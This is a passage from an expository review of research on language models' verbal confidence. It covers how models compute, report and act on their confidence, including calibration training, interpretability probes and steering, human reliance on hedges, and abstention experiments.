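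If it predicts 0, Z falls to about 0.44. When a response is more faithful than the model's other attempts at the question, the training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z, which is 1.94 for the first prediction and 1.44 for the second. The model learns most from faithful responses that it correctly judged to be faithful.

The researchers trained the models on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested them on ten datasets. Their measure of faithfulness, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to help them.

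Self-judgement made less difference to Llama than to Qwen. With the same rewards but no self-judgement, Llama reached 0.77 and Qwen only 0.51, so most of Llama's gain came from rewarding faithful confidence. Self-judgement also made Llama's factual calibration somewhat worse. The Brier score comparing the model's own certainty with the facts was 0.26 with self-judgement and 0.20 without it, although both were better than the 0.33 before training.

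After this training, a separate model turns the confidence numbers into hedges that suit the reader. The system estimates certainty separately from expressing it, much as Bang and colleagues think the brain turns private confidence into a report for a particular partner. Human judges preferred these hedges to those of an earlier method at least 95% of the time, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. But the judges weren't making decisions based on the answers. Their judgements are preference ratings, and models probably learned to avoid hedging from such ratings.

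### Do human listeners gain?

People benefit from sharing confidence with a partner if the partner's confidence is related to accuracy. Rathi and colleagues measured how often models were wrong when they sounded certain and how often people relied on them anyway.

The study included 45 bilingual people for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with the beginning of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. On average, people relied on the model 65% of the time when its reply began with a strong phrase.

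The table combines these choices with the multiple-choice test. The last column estimates how often someone who hears a strong phrase will rely on a wrong answer. It is the rate at which people relied on strong phrases multiplied by the rate at which GPT-4o was wrong when it used them.

| Language | People relied on strong phrases | GPT-4o wrong, all answers | GPT-4o wrong, strong phrases | Estimated reliance on wrong answers |
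|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 19% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 24% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 22% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 23% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o's answers were wrong less often when it used a strong phrase, so its strong phrases do carry some information. The same wasn't true of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In German, it was wrong on 77% of all its answers and on 77% of those it stated strongly, so its strong phrases didn't help listeners judge whether an answer was right.

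People also interpret the same kind of phrase differently in different languages. Models hedge more in Japanese, but this may not protect Japanese speakers, because the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Perhaps hedges are so common in Japanese that they seem like ordinary politeness. A model that learned the right amount of hedging from English listeners would therefore mislead Japanese listeners.

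The experiment isolates the effect of the phrase, but it leaves out much of what people use to judge an answer. The participants never saw the answers and could not learn from experience how reliable the model was. The estimate in the last column combines people's choices about geography questions with the models' errors on a different test. The study also had no condition in which people got accurate confidence statements, so it doesn't measure how much they would gain from them.

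People rely on plain statements even more than on strong expressions of confidence, so leaving out the confidence phrase doesn't solve the problem. Steyvers and Peters point out that people who know little about a subject are worse at judging others' expertise in it, so they may be more easily swayed by how an answer sounds.

### Do other models gain?

Models can also be listeners. In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and arguments, and answer again. Some systems add confidence scores. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), the instructions tell each model to pay special attention to the other debaters' scores and to look more closely at answers with low scores.

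But debate often helps less than it seems to. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) cites several recent studies suggesting that its gains are unstable and often come from combining the answers, not from the discussion. Suppose three models each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If they simply vote, the majority is right with probability

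0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

So a debate that improves accuracy from 70% to 78% may do no better than a silent vote. To find out whether sharing confidence helps, researchers would have to compare groups that see each other's confidence scores with groups that see only the answers, and combine the final answers the same way in both cases. Researchers made a similar comparison in 2010, using silent pairs to help show that people needed to talk.

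Good confidence scores could in principle improve on a vote. Suppose one model says "yes" with 90% confidence and two others say "no" with 60% each. If the scores are calibrated and the errors are independent, the odds in favour of "yes" are

(0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)² = 4

The lone model therefore has an 80% chance of being right, so the group should overrule the majority. But if the lone model is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the probability that "yes" is correct falls to 40%. A group that trusted the model's stated confidence would do worse than one that just counted votes.

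*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also points out that even if a model's confidence scores are well calibrated, the other models in a debate may ignore them or change their answers in the wrong way. The researchers therefore use reinforcement learning to train each model both to give a calibrated score from 0 to 10 and to use the scores it receives.

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* relies less on the listening models. Two models answer a question before and after one round of discussion, and a separate rule combines their answers and confidence scores into a final answer with its own score.

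A model's stated confidence can help even when no other model is involved. Damani and colleagues had their trained model answer each question several times, then took a vote weighted by each answer's stated confidence. Across seven datasets, this was more accurate than an unweighted vote or one weighted by the probabilities the model gave to its own text. Confidence reports trained with a scoring rule thus improved the model's own final answer. This use is closer to control than to communication, although the researchers' program, rather than the model, counted the votes.

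## What inside a language model produces the confidence it states?

When a language model writes "90%" after an answer, it may be reporting an assessment it made while answering, or it may work out the number only because someone asked. The number may come from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, or from a separate evaluation of whether the answer fits the question. Training helps explain why these numbers are often too high, but not how the network arrives at them. To find out, researchers change the activations of models that anyone can download and inspect, and see how the stated confidence changes.

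### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists disagree about a similar question in people and animals. On a first-order account, a single signal produces both the decision and the confidence in it. The model of the rats' choices between odours is first-order, because the same noisy reading determines both whether the rat goes left or right and how confident it is. On a second-order account, such as the one Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw published in 2017, confidence also depends on signals that are partly separate from those that produce the decision.

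The accounts differ most clearly over mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between A and B, and her evidence makes A 70% likely, so she picks A. If she has no other evidence, her confidence in A can't be below 50%, because she would then have picked B. But suppose a separate, independent piece of evidence makes B 80% likely. The odds in favour of A become

(0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.58

This is a probability of about 37%, so she can now tell that she has probably made a mistake. The typists who slowed down after their own errors seem to have had a similar signal.

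According to the first-order account, a language model's stated confidence is a readout of its token probabilities, since these determine which answer it writes. Low stated confidence is consistent with this account, because an open question has many possible answers and even the most likely one may have a probability well below 50%. A better test is whether stated confidence contains information that the token probabilities lack.

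### Tracing confidence through Gemma

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, ran this test and looked for where confidence first appears. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google. It has 62 layers and 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Gemma answered 77% of a set of trivia questions correctly. The researchers then showed it each question again with its answer, and asked it to rate that answer, without writing out any reasoning, on the ten-label scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

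Gemma computes a list of activations for every token and updates the list layer by layer. Through a mechanism called attention, it can use the activations of earlier tokens but not those of later ones. The request for a rating came after the answer, so Gemma had not yet reached the request when it processed the line break straight after the answer. If the activations at that line break influence the rating, Gemma must have assessed its answer before it was asked to. If it assesses answers only on request, the assessment should first appear at the colon that ends the prompt, where Gemma writes its rating.

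The researchers first steered Gemma with a confidence direction made from the highest-rated and lowest-rated trials. They used only correct answers, so that the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding this direction at the line break raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break.

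Next, they replaced the activations at the answer with averages from other trials, and Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer, a method called activation patching. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. This was expected, because the model computes the rating directly from the activations there.

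To test whether the line break stored an assessment of the answer or only the answer itself, the researchers took its activations from a trial with a low rating and put them into a trial with a high one, leaving the question and answer unchanged. Gemma's rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two trials with similar ratings had much less effect, so the line break must carry information about confidence that can affect the rating even for a different question.

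Finally, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between particular tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. Confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the final colon. They call this cached confidence because the model stores it before reporting it.

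The researchers think the route through the line break after the answer is the main one, but not the only one. The evidence that this route exists is strong, but the evidence that it is the main one is weaker. Most ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked it, and restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence. With the longer prompt that listed all ten labels, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the information could pass through the hundred or more tokens in between. The longer prompt did show that the line break passes on information about the answer, because hiding the answer's last token from everything after it changed 50% of ratings, but only 20% if the line break could still use it.

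The pattern also appeared in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It was less clear in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Restoring or swapping the line break's activations changed Magistral's ratings, but overwriting them with averages did not. Its written reasoning also carried information about confidence, especially towards the end, so the model apparently did not need the line break.

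The design weakens the conclusion that the assessment is automatic, because the prompt began by stating that Gemma would see a question and an answer it had given before. Gemma had no information that it would have to rate the answer, but people often show someone an earlier answer to have it checked, so the opening sentence may have prompted the assessment.

### More than token probabilities

To test the first-order account, Kumaran and colleagues summarised the token probabilities of each answer in six ways, such as their average and their lowest value. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the colon before the answer, where Gemma chooses the answer's first word, had no effect on the ratings.

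The gap between 10% and 38% needs some care, because it compares six numbers with thousands of activations. The activations could help predict the ratings for reasons that have little to do with answer quality, such as the question's topic. Even with the extra information, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

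Token probabilities also depend on the prompt that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models and calculated the probability of each answer after different prompts. The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The models' stated confidence scored 0.70, so the choice of prompt determined which measure looked better.

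Gemma's token probabilities came from the prompt that produced the answer, but its ratings came from a later prompt, which could have distorted the result. However, Gemma had also rated its answers in the first run, and the average token probability explained only 5% of the variance in those ratings, compared with 8% in the later ones. The mismatch therefore doesn't seem to explain the weak link between token probabilities and ratings. Gemma's ratings in the two runs correlated at 0.63, so they depended on both the prompt and the answer.

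These results make it unlikely that Gemma just reads its stated confidence off its token probabilities. They fit a second-order account, but second-order confidence need not be accurate. Kumaran and colleagues point out that people often become more confident in an option because they have chosen it.

### Two separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied why stated confidence so often differs from accuracy, using three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, with no mention of confidence, then trained a linear probe to predict how often it would be right from its activations before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate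 its chances of being right without solving the problem.

Each linear probe has a direction in the space of activations, so the researchers could compare the direction for accuracy with the direction for stated confidence. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It was below 0.04 in every layer. The researchers also compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for stated confidence, and these were about as unrelated as sets chosen at random.

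This shows that researchers can change the confidence a model states without changing its signal for accuracy. It doesn't by itself show that stated confidence and the signal are unrelated across questions. Two thermometers in the same room usually rise and fall together, even though someone could warm one with a match without affecting the other.

Miao and Ungar recorded whether a model was confident on each question and whether it usually answered correctly. They then compared the direction in its activations from low to high confidence with the direction from low to high accuracy. When the model only rated its chances of being right, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached 0.26, so its confidence partly reflected its ability. When it had to give a rating and then solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the activations associated with high confidence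 resembled those for questions the model usually got wrong.

Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of competence. But the prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activations before the model had written anything. So the cause must have been the instruction to solve the problem, not any written reasoning.

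They also used the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model was to be right on each question, then steered the model's stated confidence towards that estimate. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.15–0.36 to 0.03–0.11. The model evidently contains useful information about its accuracy that its reports don't reflect. But the estimates came from the probe, which the researchers had trained on the model's right and wrong answers.

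*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the same pattern in a forecasting model. Probes found a well-calibrated signal before the model had written any reasoning, but the model's stated probability distorted that signal.

### Components that raise confidence

If the information is there, something must be distorting it before the model states its confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause in two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced wrong answers with correct ones and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed. They kept the cases in which the correct answer made the model much less confident.

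They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the original high confidence. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 in either model eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same for different sets of questions. These components acted at the last token of the prompt, the equivalent of the final colon in Gemma.

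To see what these components respond to, the researchers tried other replacements in Qwen. In one example, they asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician, and the model said "architect". The table shows the average effect of each kind of replacement on the preference for high numbers.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
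| Same answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible but wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

The correct answer reduced confidence about as much as a nonsensical one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components make the model confident in what it has said, whether or not the statement is true.

That may not hold for everything the model does when it rates itself, because the researchers had selected cases in which the truth lowered its confidence. When they repeated the search on cases in which the truth raised it, the ten most important components were all different. The model may therefore also have components that respond to correctness, which the main analysis excluded.

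Adjusting ten of the components improved calibration. For questions about facts of varying popularity, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. But calibration can improve just because a model lowers all its ratings, as Ada's perfectly calibrated 60% shows. Rescaling the model's ratings afterward with a standard formula produced lower errors than adjusting the components in all four comparisons Zhao and colleagues report. They present the adjustments as evidence about what causes overconfidence and don't claim they are the best way to correct it.

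Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found a different mechanism in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model puzzles, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, a white or a blue box. If the model learns that the pencil isn't in the red or the white box, it can be certain that the pencil is in the blue one, but if it learns only that the pencil isn't in the white box, it should be uncertain. When it should have been uncertain, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words like "is" or "might", 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

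The researchers used a transcoder, which approximates parts of the network using more readable units called features. They identified the 20 features that contributed most to words of doubt. Suppressing them made the model sound certain in every puzzle where it had correctly sounded unsure. Suppressing the 20 features most specific to certainty changed nothing. This model seems to express certainty by default, and doubt only when a few features override that default.

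Amplifying the doubt features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers in words, and 30 of 82 where the model should have said "I don't know". It corrected only 1 of 241 numerical ratings. So an internal signal of doubt can affect a model's words while barely affecting its ratings. Some of the ratings may not be mistakes, though. A rating of 5 might reflect certainty that nobody can tell where the pencil is.

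### Does the report depend on the answer?

A judgement about an answer should change if the answer changes. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, they collected up to 30 of the model's own answers and found that the distribution of its confidence ratings was often nearly identical from one answer to the next. An analysis of attention also suggested that the ratings depended less on the answer than on the question. Seo and colleagues call this answer-independence and consider it a main cause of overconfidence.

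Identical ratings are not always a fault, because some of the 30 answers to a question may have meant the same thing and should then have received the same rating. The result could also be reconciled with the experiment in which Gemma's ratings collapsed without its answer. That experiment replaced the answer with a meaningless average, while Seo and colleagues compared answers that the model might plausibly have given. A model's ratings could depend on whether an answer makes sense without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

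Kim and Kang's results support this explanation. They inserted answers of their own choosing and asked models to rate them. When the inserted answer belonged to a different question, average confidence was 18%. But the models gave the right answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a wrong answer another model gave to the same question. In 22% of these pairs, they rated the right answer lower.

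Models are also more confident in their own wrong answers than in those from other sources. In Kim and Kang's study, a model's confidence was about 4 points higher for its own wrong answer than for another model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a stronger effect when the prompt shows who gave the answer. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when they came from the user, but up to 60% when they came from the model.

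### Can an evaluation be real and its report distorted?

A model could assess its answers reasonably well but report the assessment badly. Suppose it internally gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 30% chance, and the components that produce the report multiply the odds by 6. The odds rise from 1.5 to 9 for the first answer and from 0.43 to 2.57 for the second, so the model states 90% and 72%. Both reports are much too high, so calibration is poor, but discrimination is unaffected because the answer more likely to be right still gets the higher number.

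Discrimination gets worse if the model then rounds its reports. If it states "95%" for two answers, a listener can't tell which is more likely to be right, even if the model's internal confidence in them differs. Small models often do something like this. In Cacioli (2026), *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.55. A probe on its activations reached 0.84.

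The results from the larger Gemma and from Zhao and colleagues fit this picture. In Gemma, an assessment appears after the answer and reaches the final colon about halfway through the layers. In the smaller Qwen, most of the components that raise confidence are in the last third of the layers, where they could distort an assessment that already exists. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has shown both stages in one model. Brain scans by Bang and colleagues suggested a similar order in people, who seemed to form private confidence first and adjust their report to their partner later.

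Some disagreements between the studies may come from differences in their methods.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | When the model states its confidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | 7 to 27 billion | After answering | The model stores an assessment before anyone requests it |
| Miao and Ungar | 7 to 8 billion | Before answering | Stated confidence and accuracy have separate directions |
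| Zhao and colleagues | 3 billion, with a check at 7 billion | After answering | A small group of components raises confidence in the model's own answer |
| Seo and colleagues | 8 to 9 billion | After answering | Ratings change little from one answer to another |
| Mazzaccara and colleagues | 4 billion | In the answer itself, or as a rating in its place | The model sounds certain unless a few features override it |

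The timing matters because prediction and judgement are different tasks, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out. Before answering, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, but afterwards it can also consider the answer it gave. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia would say "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. Its confidence should be 70% before it answers, then close to 100% if it said Canberra and close to zero if it said Sydney. A model that says "70%" after either answer is repeating its prediction, and to Seo and colleagues its confidence would look independent of its answer. Miao and Ungar's models had no answer to assess, so those results don't contradict the finding that Gemma assesses its answers.

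Model size probably matters too. Gemma 3 27B used the whole range of labels and separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemma 3 4B, but the two studies also used different prompts. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' confidence changes less when researchers word the request differently. The largest model in the table has 27 billion parameters, so these experiments don't show what happens inside the strongest current models.

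Gemma assesses its answer before anyone asks it to, and a model could use such an assessment to control its own behaviour, while the push towards high numbers looks more like a learned way of talking to people. But a model might learn to assess answers because this helps it predict the next words. In the text that models learn from, what follows an answer often depends on whether the answer was right, as when one forum user corrects another. Researchers have to look at a model's choices to find out whether it also acts on the assessment.

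### Training a better report

If a model's activations contain more information about its accuracy than its reports do, training might narrow that gap. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and Cacioli turned the number of right answers to each question into a target for the model's stated confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

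Cacioli's preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn false answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, and the model learned to be confident about everything. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51 on new questions, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

In an unplanned step, Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.77, compared with 0.70 for a measure based on the model's token probabilities. It stayed at about 0.50 when Cacioli shuffled the targets between questions, so the improvement depended on pairing each question with its own target. But the model now stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right on 22% of the answers it marked 5% and on 77% of those it marked 95%, and its overall accuracy was still only 50%.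 On multiple-choice questions from a different test, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

Cacioli describes this as teaching the model to report how consistent its answers are, but the training taught it to predict whether it was right. The targets counted right answers, so setting them required an answer key. If the model had given the wrong answer "Sydney" ten times, its target would have been 5%, despite its perfect consistency. The model may have learned to make these predictions without using any assessment it already made.

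Seo and colleagues trained models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, to make the models' confidence ratings depend more on the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.77 on trivia, but only from 0.51 to 0.58 on logic questions. Gemma 2 9B reached 0.77 on trivia with this method and 0.83 with *ConfTuner*, which rewards accurate ratings without using such pairs. Either Gemma 2's main problem is not that its ratings depend too little on the answer, or a general reward for accuracy also reduces that problem.

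None of these results shows whether training fixes how the model reports its confidence or teaches it a new way to assess itself. Researchers could test this by training a probe on the original model's activations after it answers, then applying the probe to the trained model. If the probe worked as well as before, and swapping those activations between trials changed the trained model's reports more than the original model's, then training would mainly have improved how the model reports an assessment it already made.

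## Does a language model act on the confidence it states?

When a model writes "I'm only 40% sure" and then declines to answer, its stated confidence may or may not have affected the decision. A single state inside the model could produce both, without the words having any effect. Similarly, a barometer falls before a storm because both depend on air pressure, but moving the needle wouldn't cause a storm. The words could also affect the decision, because a language model takes in everything it has already written each time it chooses the next token.

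Each possibility needs its own evidence. If stated confidence predicts a model's decisions, the two probably share a cause. If changing the model's activations also changes its decisions, those activations help control the decisions. To find out whether the report itself affects decisions, researchers have to change the words of the report while keeping everything before them the same.

### How confidence affects abstention

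Kumaran and colleagues studied abstention in four steps, mostly with GPT-4o. First, the model answered 1,000 four-option questions without the option to abstain and got 63.7% right. They measured both its token-probability confidence and the confidence it stated at this step, so the option to abstain could not have affected either.

They then added the option to abstain and warned that some questions might have no correct answer. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. For every 100 questions, it avoided about 23 wrong answers but gave up about 34 right ones.

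Although this was a poor trade, GPT-4o's choices did depend on its confidence. An extra 10 points of token-probability confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had about ten times as much influence as the difficulty of the question, its wording or how easily the relevant facts could be looked up. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which the researchers call its implicit threshold. If C is its confidence in percent, the fitted curve is roughly

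P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − 77)/20))

The model abstains 73% of the time at 57% confidence and still abstains 27% of the time at 97% confidence. The threshold is the midpoint of this gradual decline in abstention.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as expected if it was answering questions it would otherwise have declined.

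This shows that an internal state controls abstention, but it is less clear that the state is confidence in the answer. The researchers built the steering direction by ranking trials by how much more probability Gemma gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the direction may reflect a general leaning towards answering. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given confidence. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstention option, which largely determines whether Gemma abstains.

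Finally, the researchers told the models to estimate their confidence silently and abstain if it was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but did not follow the instruction exactly. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was about

T = 1.8 × C − 97.6

If a model followed the instruction, T would equal C. GPT-4o was much more cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time if told to abstain below 46%. When it was 60% confident, it abstained half the time if told to abstain below about 10%.

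With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models studied, even after controlling for token-probability confidence. This is surprising because stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.3 to 0.4). The models gave their ratings in a separate run and did not see them when deciding whether to abstain, so the ratings cannot have caused the decisions. The ratings and the decisions must both have depended on something that token probabilities don't capture.

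### Truth or commitment?

Kumaran followed this up by asking what stated confidence predicts best. The models rated their confidence in their answers before being told that they could commit them to a user or say "I don't know", and they chose without seeing their ratings. Here "commit" only means letting the answer through, without staking a reputation on it as a person does by saying "I'm certain".

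Kumaran measured how well the ratings separated committed answers from withheld ones, and how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The difference is the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

For example, if committed answers got higher ratings than withheld ones in 75% of pairs, and right answers got higher ratings than wrong ones in 60% of pairs, the gap would be 0.15. The gap averaged 0.16 across eight models and 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale. For token-probability confidence, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

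Models that reason in writing before they answer showed the same pattern, with a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, including on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. All the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so their decisions carried some information about whether the answers were correct.

A gap doesn't necessarily mean that stated confidence contains anything besides a judgement about truth. Suppose a model rates 100 answers at 80% and another 100 at 50%, and both ratings are perfectly calibrated. If it commits to every answer rated 80% and withholds the rest, the ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But 50 of the withheld answers are right and 20 of the committed ones are wrong, so the AUROC for correctness is only

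(80 × 50 + ½ × (80 × 20 + 50 × 50)) / (130 × 70) ≈ 0.66

The gap is 0.34, even though the model rated every answer honestly and acted only on its rating.

To test this explanation, Kumaran used token-probability confidence to represent the evidence for each answer, as it was the best available guide to correctness in the models that don't reason in writing. He fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from token-probability confidence, and kept only the part of each rating that the line did not predict. If two answers have the same token probability but the model rates one at 90% and the other at 60%, this remainder is 30 points higher for the first.

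The part of stated confidence that token-probability confidence did not explain still predicted whether the model would commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64 across eight combinations of model and dataset. It did not predict correctness (median 0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of token-probability confidence that stated confidence did not explain predicted both correctness (median AUROC 0.69) and the decision to commit (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that has little to do with whether the answer is correct.

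A simpler interpretation is that the rating and the decision contain the same mistakes. A model that is wrongly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will rate that answer highly and also commit to it. Kumaran assumes that if the model only applied a threshold to a noisy judgement of truth, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither the decision nor correctness. This is true only if the errors in the rating don't affect the decision. If they do, the remainder will predict the decision but not correctness, as he found. His analysis is therefore good evidence that the rating and the decision share a cause partly unrelated to truth, but not that this cause is a separate readiness to commit.

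Either interpretation is a problem for users, because a high confidence rating is better evidence that the model will keep its answer than that the answer is right.

Kumaran also looked for the shared cause in the activations of Gemma 4 31B, just after it had answered and before it learned that it could abstain. A linear probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. A probe for the decision reached only 0.68 before Gemma had answered, so most of this information appeared once the model had an answer to assess.

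He then made a steering direction from answers with high and low ratings, and removed the part it shared with the direction for token-probability confidence. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it already abstained on only about 15% of questions. So an internal state tied specifically to stated confidence can change what the model does, at least in Gemma 4, though Kumaran says the rating itself doesn't cause the decision. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

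### When wrong answers cost more

If models use their confidence to decide when to answer, they should become more cautious when mistakes are penalized more heavily. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with a method they call RiskEval. They told ten models that a right answer scored 1 point, "ABSTAIN" scored 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ varied between 0.1 and 100. They also asked the models to state their confidence.

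The threshold for answering is λ/(1 + λ), as it was for the training reward with the same scoring. Suppose the penalty is 10 and the model is 80% confident. The threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, so it should abstain. If it answers, its expected score is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2

The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made little difference.

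The researchers then calculated how each model would have scored if a simple program had made the decision by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold. The table shows the results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + λ so that high penalties don't dominate the average.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model deciding | Score with the program deciding |
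|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.004 |

The program did better in every case, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the models had useful information about their uncertainty but didn't act on it. The evidence is most convincing for GPT-5 nano, which usually answered even though its average stated confidence was far below 91%. At these penalties, its decisions agreed with its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

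But the program's scores were still negative, and refusing every question would have scored zero. On these questions, the program gained mainly by refusing more often, because the models were badly overconfident about the answers they gave. Answering at a penalty of 10 is consistent with being more than 91% sure, as some models often claimed to be, but that confidence was too high. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the models found easier, the program raised their scores by only 0.02 to 0.16, averaged over all penalties.

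The prompt also told the models to provide their best answer and mentioned abstaining only in the scoring rule, which may have encouraged them to answer. The researchers never gave the threshold, so the models had to work it out from the penalty.

### Which questions, and how many?

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still barely respond to the penalty for a wrong answer. Kumaran and colleagues showed that a model's confidence affects which questions it declines, while Wang and colleagues showed that the penalty barely affects how many it declines. Suppose a model always abstains when its confidence is below 77%. Its decisions depend entirely on its confidence, but it uses the same threshold whatever the penalty, when it should use 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

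Prompt wording seems to have a large effect on how many questions a model declines. Kumaran usually warned models in the prompt that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without this warning, they declined fewer questions overall, but their stated confidence still predicted their decisions to answer or decline better than it predicted correctness.

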